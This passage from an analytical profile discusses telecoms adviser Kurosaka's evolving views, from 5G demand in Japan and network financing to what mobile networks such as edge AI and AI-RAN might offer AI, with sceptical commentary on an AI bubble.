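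Simulated data do not fit well with his list of what good data should be, because they are neither first-party records of real events nor fresh in the ordinary sense. If developers can produce them in quantity, the data shortage is also less serious than he suggested. The two positions are compatible if developers train mostly on simulations and use real measurements to correct them, since a simulated factory floor may be cleaner and less slippery than the real one. Kurosaka did not make that argument in the slides, although it would strengthen his case for the networks that carry the measurements.

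### From 5G to networks for AI

Kurosaka was interested in machines and physical places before the AI boom. In a May 2021 lecture, *5Gへの正しい期待の仕方* (roughly, "the right way to have expectations of 5G"), he said that 5G had finally made his telecoms work and his work on data sharing overlap. His data work included a post as auditor of the Information Bank Consortium, dated from 2018 in the lecture slides. An information bank (情報銀行) manages and shares a person's data on that person's behalf. Kurosaka's opinion of the scheme is not on record.

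He cited Delta Air Lines, whose chief executive had described travel as everything from planning a trip to unpacking at home. An audience member asked whether an airline that moved into all those services might eventually own no aircraft. In his written answer, Kurosaka agreed that American infrastructure businesses were moving towards owning less. But he thought 5G might speed up the digital transformation of physical space, and wondered whether a company without assets could then meet its responsibilities. He added that as online services became ordinary, physical things might become scarcer and more valuable, and companies might return to owning them.

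By February 2024 he had turned this into a general account of mobile networks. As he described it, networks up to 4G connected people, and operators made money by extending coverage and raising speeds. From 5G onwards, networks connect objects and their surroundings, with the aim of linking computing to the physical world, and many services will not work without a connection. Generative AI had a small place in this account, as a way to make interfaces smoother. He listed it last among six examples of future services, after such things as smart cities and real-time healthcare. By September 2025, AI had become his main reason for rethinking what networks are for.

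#### The trouble with 5G in Japan

In a March 2023 analysis that he reused in the 2025 slides, Kurosaka described weak demand for 5G in Japan. He wrote that the country's 4G service was so good that people had little visible need for anything better. Many valuable customers also spend their time in buildings and trains, where operators find it hard to provide high-frequency 5G. Japan did have strong basic demand for mobile data and good supporting infrastructure, including power and towers.

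The following month he commented on plans for millimetre-wave 5G, which uses very high frequencies, in *５Ｇビジネスデザインワーキンググループ（第７回）へのコメント* (2023). He suggested combining it with other technologies to get both speed and stability, and asked the ministry's group to examine specific uses, their expected economic effects and the obstacles more closely.

His 2024 proposals also covered how to finance networks. He argued that industry and society depend on phone operators to invest, and that waiting until operators have enough incentive would delay the networks users want. He suggested bringing in new kinds of company, such as system integrators and owners of equipment sites, and using project finance, private equity and perhaps spectrum auctions. He also wanted to revisit competition policy, including whether network slicing, which divides a physical network into virtual ones with different qualities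 of service, conflicts with net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all traffic equally.

#### What networks could offer AI

In September 2025 Kurosaka went back to three technologies from his 2023 presentation and asked what they could do for AI. One was OpenRAN, a way of building the radio part of a mobile network from different suppliers' equipment. The others were cloud-native networks, which run network functions as cloud software, and greener equipment. He said plainly that the technologies themselves do not change easily and that the task was to give them a new context. His suggestions included:

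- Computing power. In AI-RAN, the computers that run a radio network also run AI.
- Edge AI, which processes data close to where a machine needs the answer. A robot could then react without waiting for a distant data centre.
- Verifiable training data, with an operator's authentication as a basis for guaranteeing quality.
- A steady supply of data around the clock, through duplicate connections outside the radio network.
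- Base stations designed for particular uses, such as drones.

The edge computing idea is the easiest to defend, because distance causes delay that some machines cannot tolerate. The data proposal depends on what operators would guarantee. They are well placed to confirm which SIM card or device sent the data, but they would need to know much more about a factory to vouch for its measurements.

A sceptic could also see the whole list as a symptom of the bubble. In 2023 the industry promoted the equipment as efficient and as a way to avoid relying on dominant suppliers, and it gained a new justification once AI was attracting the money. Kurosaka advises telecoms operators, who would benefit if governments and investors accepted that justification. He also predicted that society's demand for making AI more appropriate (適正化) would create a large market, but he did not estimate its size.

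His own warning about the bubble applies here. An operator that installs computers for AI in its radio network is betting that customers will still pay for them after a crash, and the slides include neither costs nor a demand forecast. A factory might keep paying for edge AI on a working production line, since it would need it whatever happened to AI shares. Providing spare computing power to AI developers is riskier, because they could cut their spending just as the equipment came into service.
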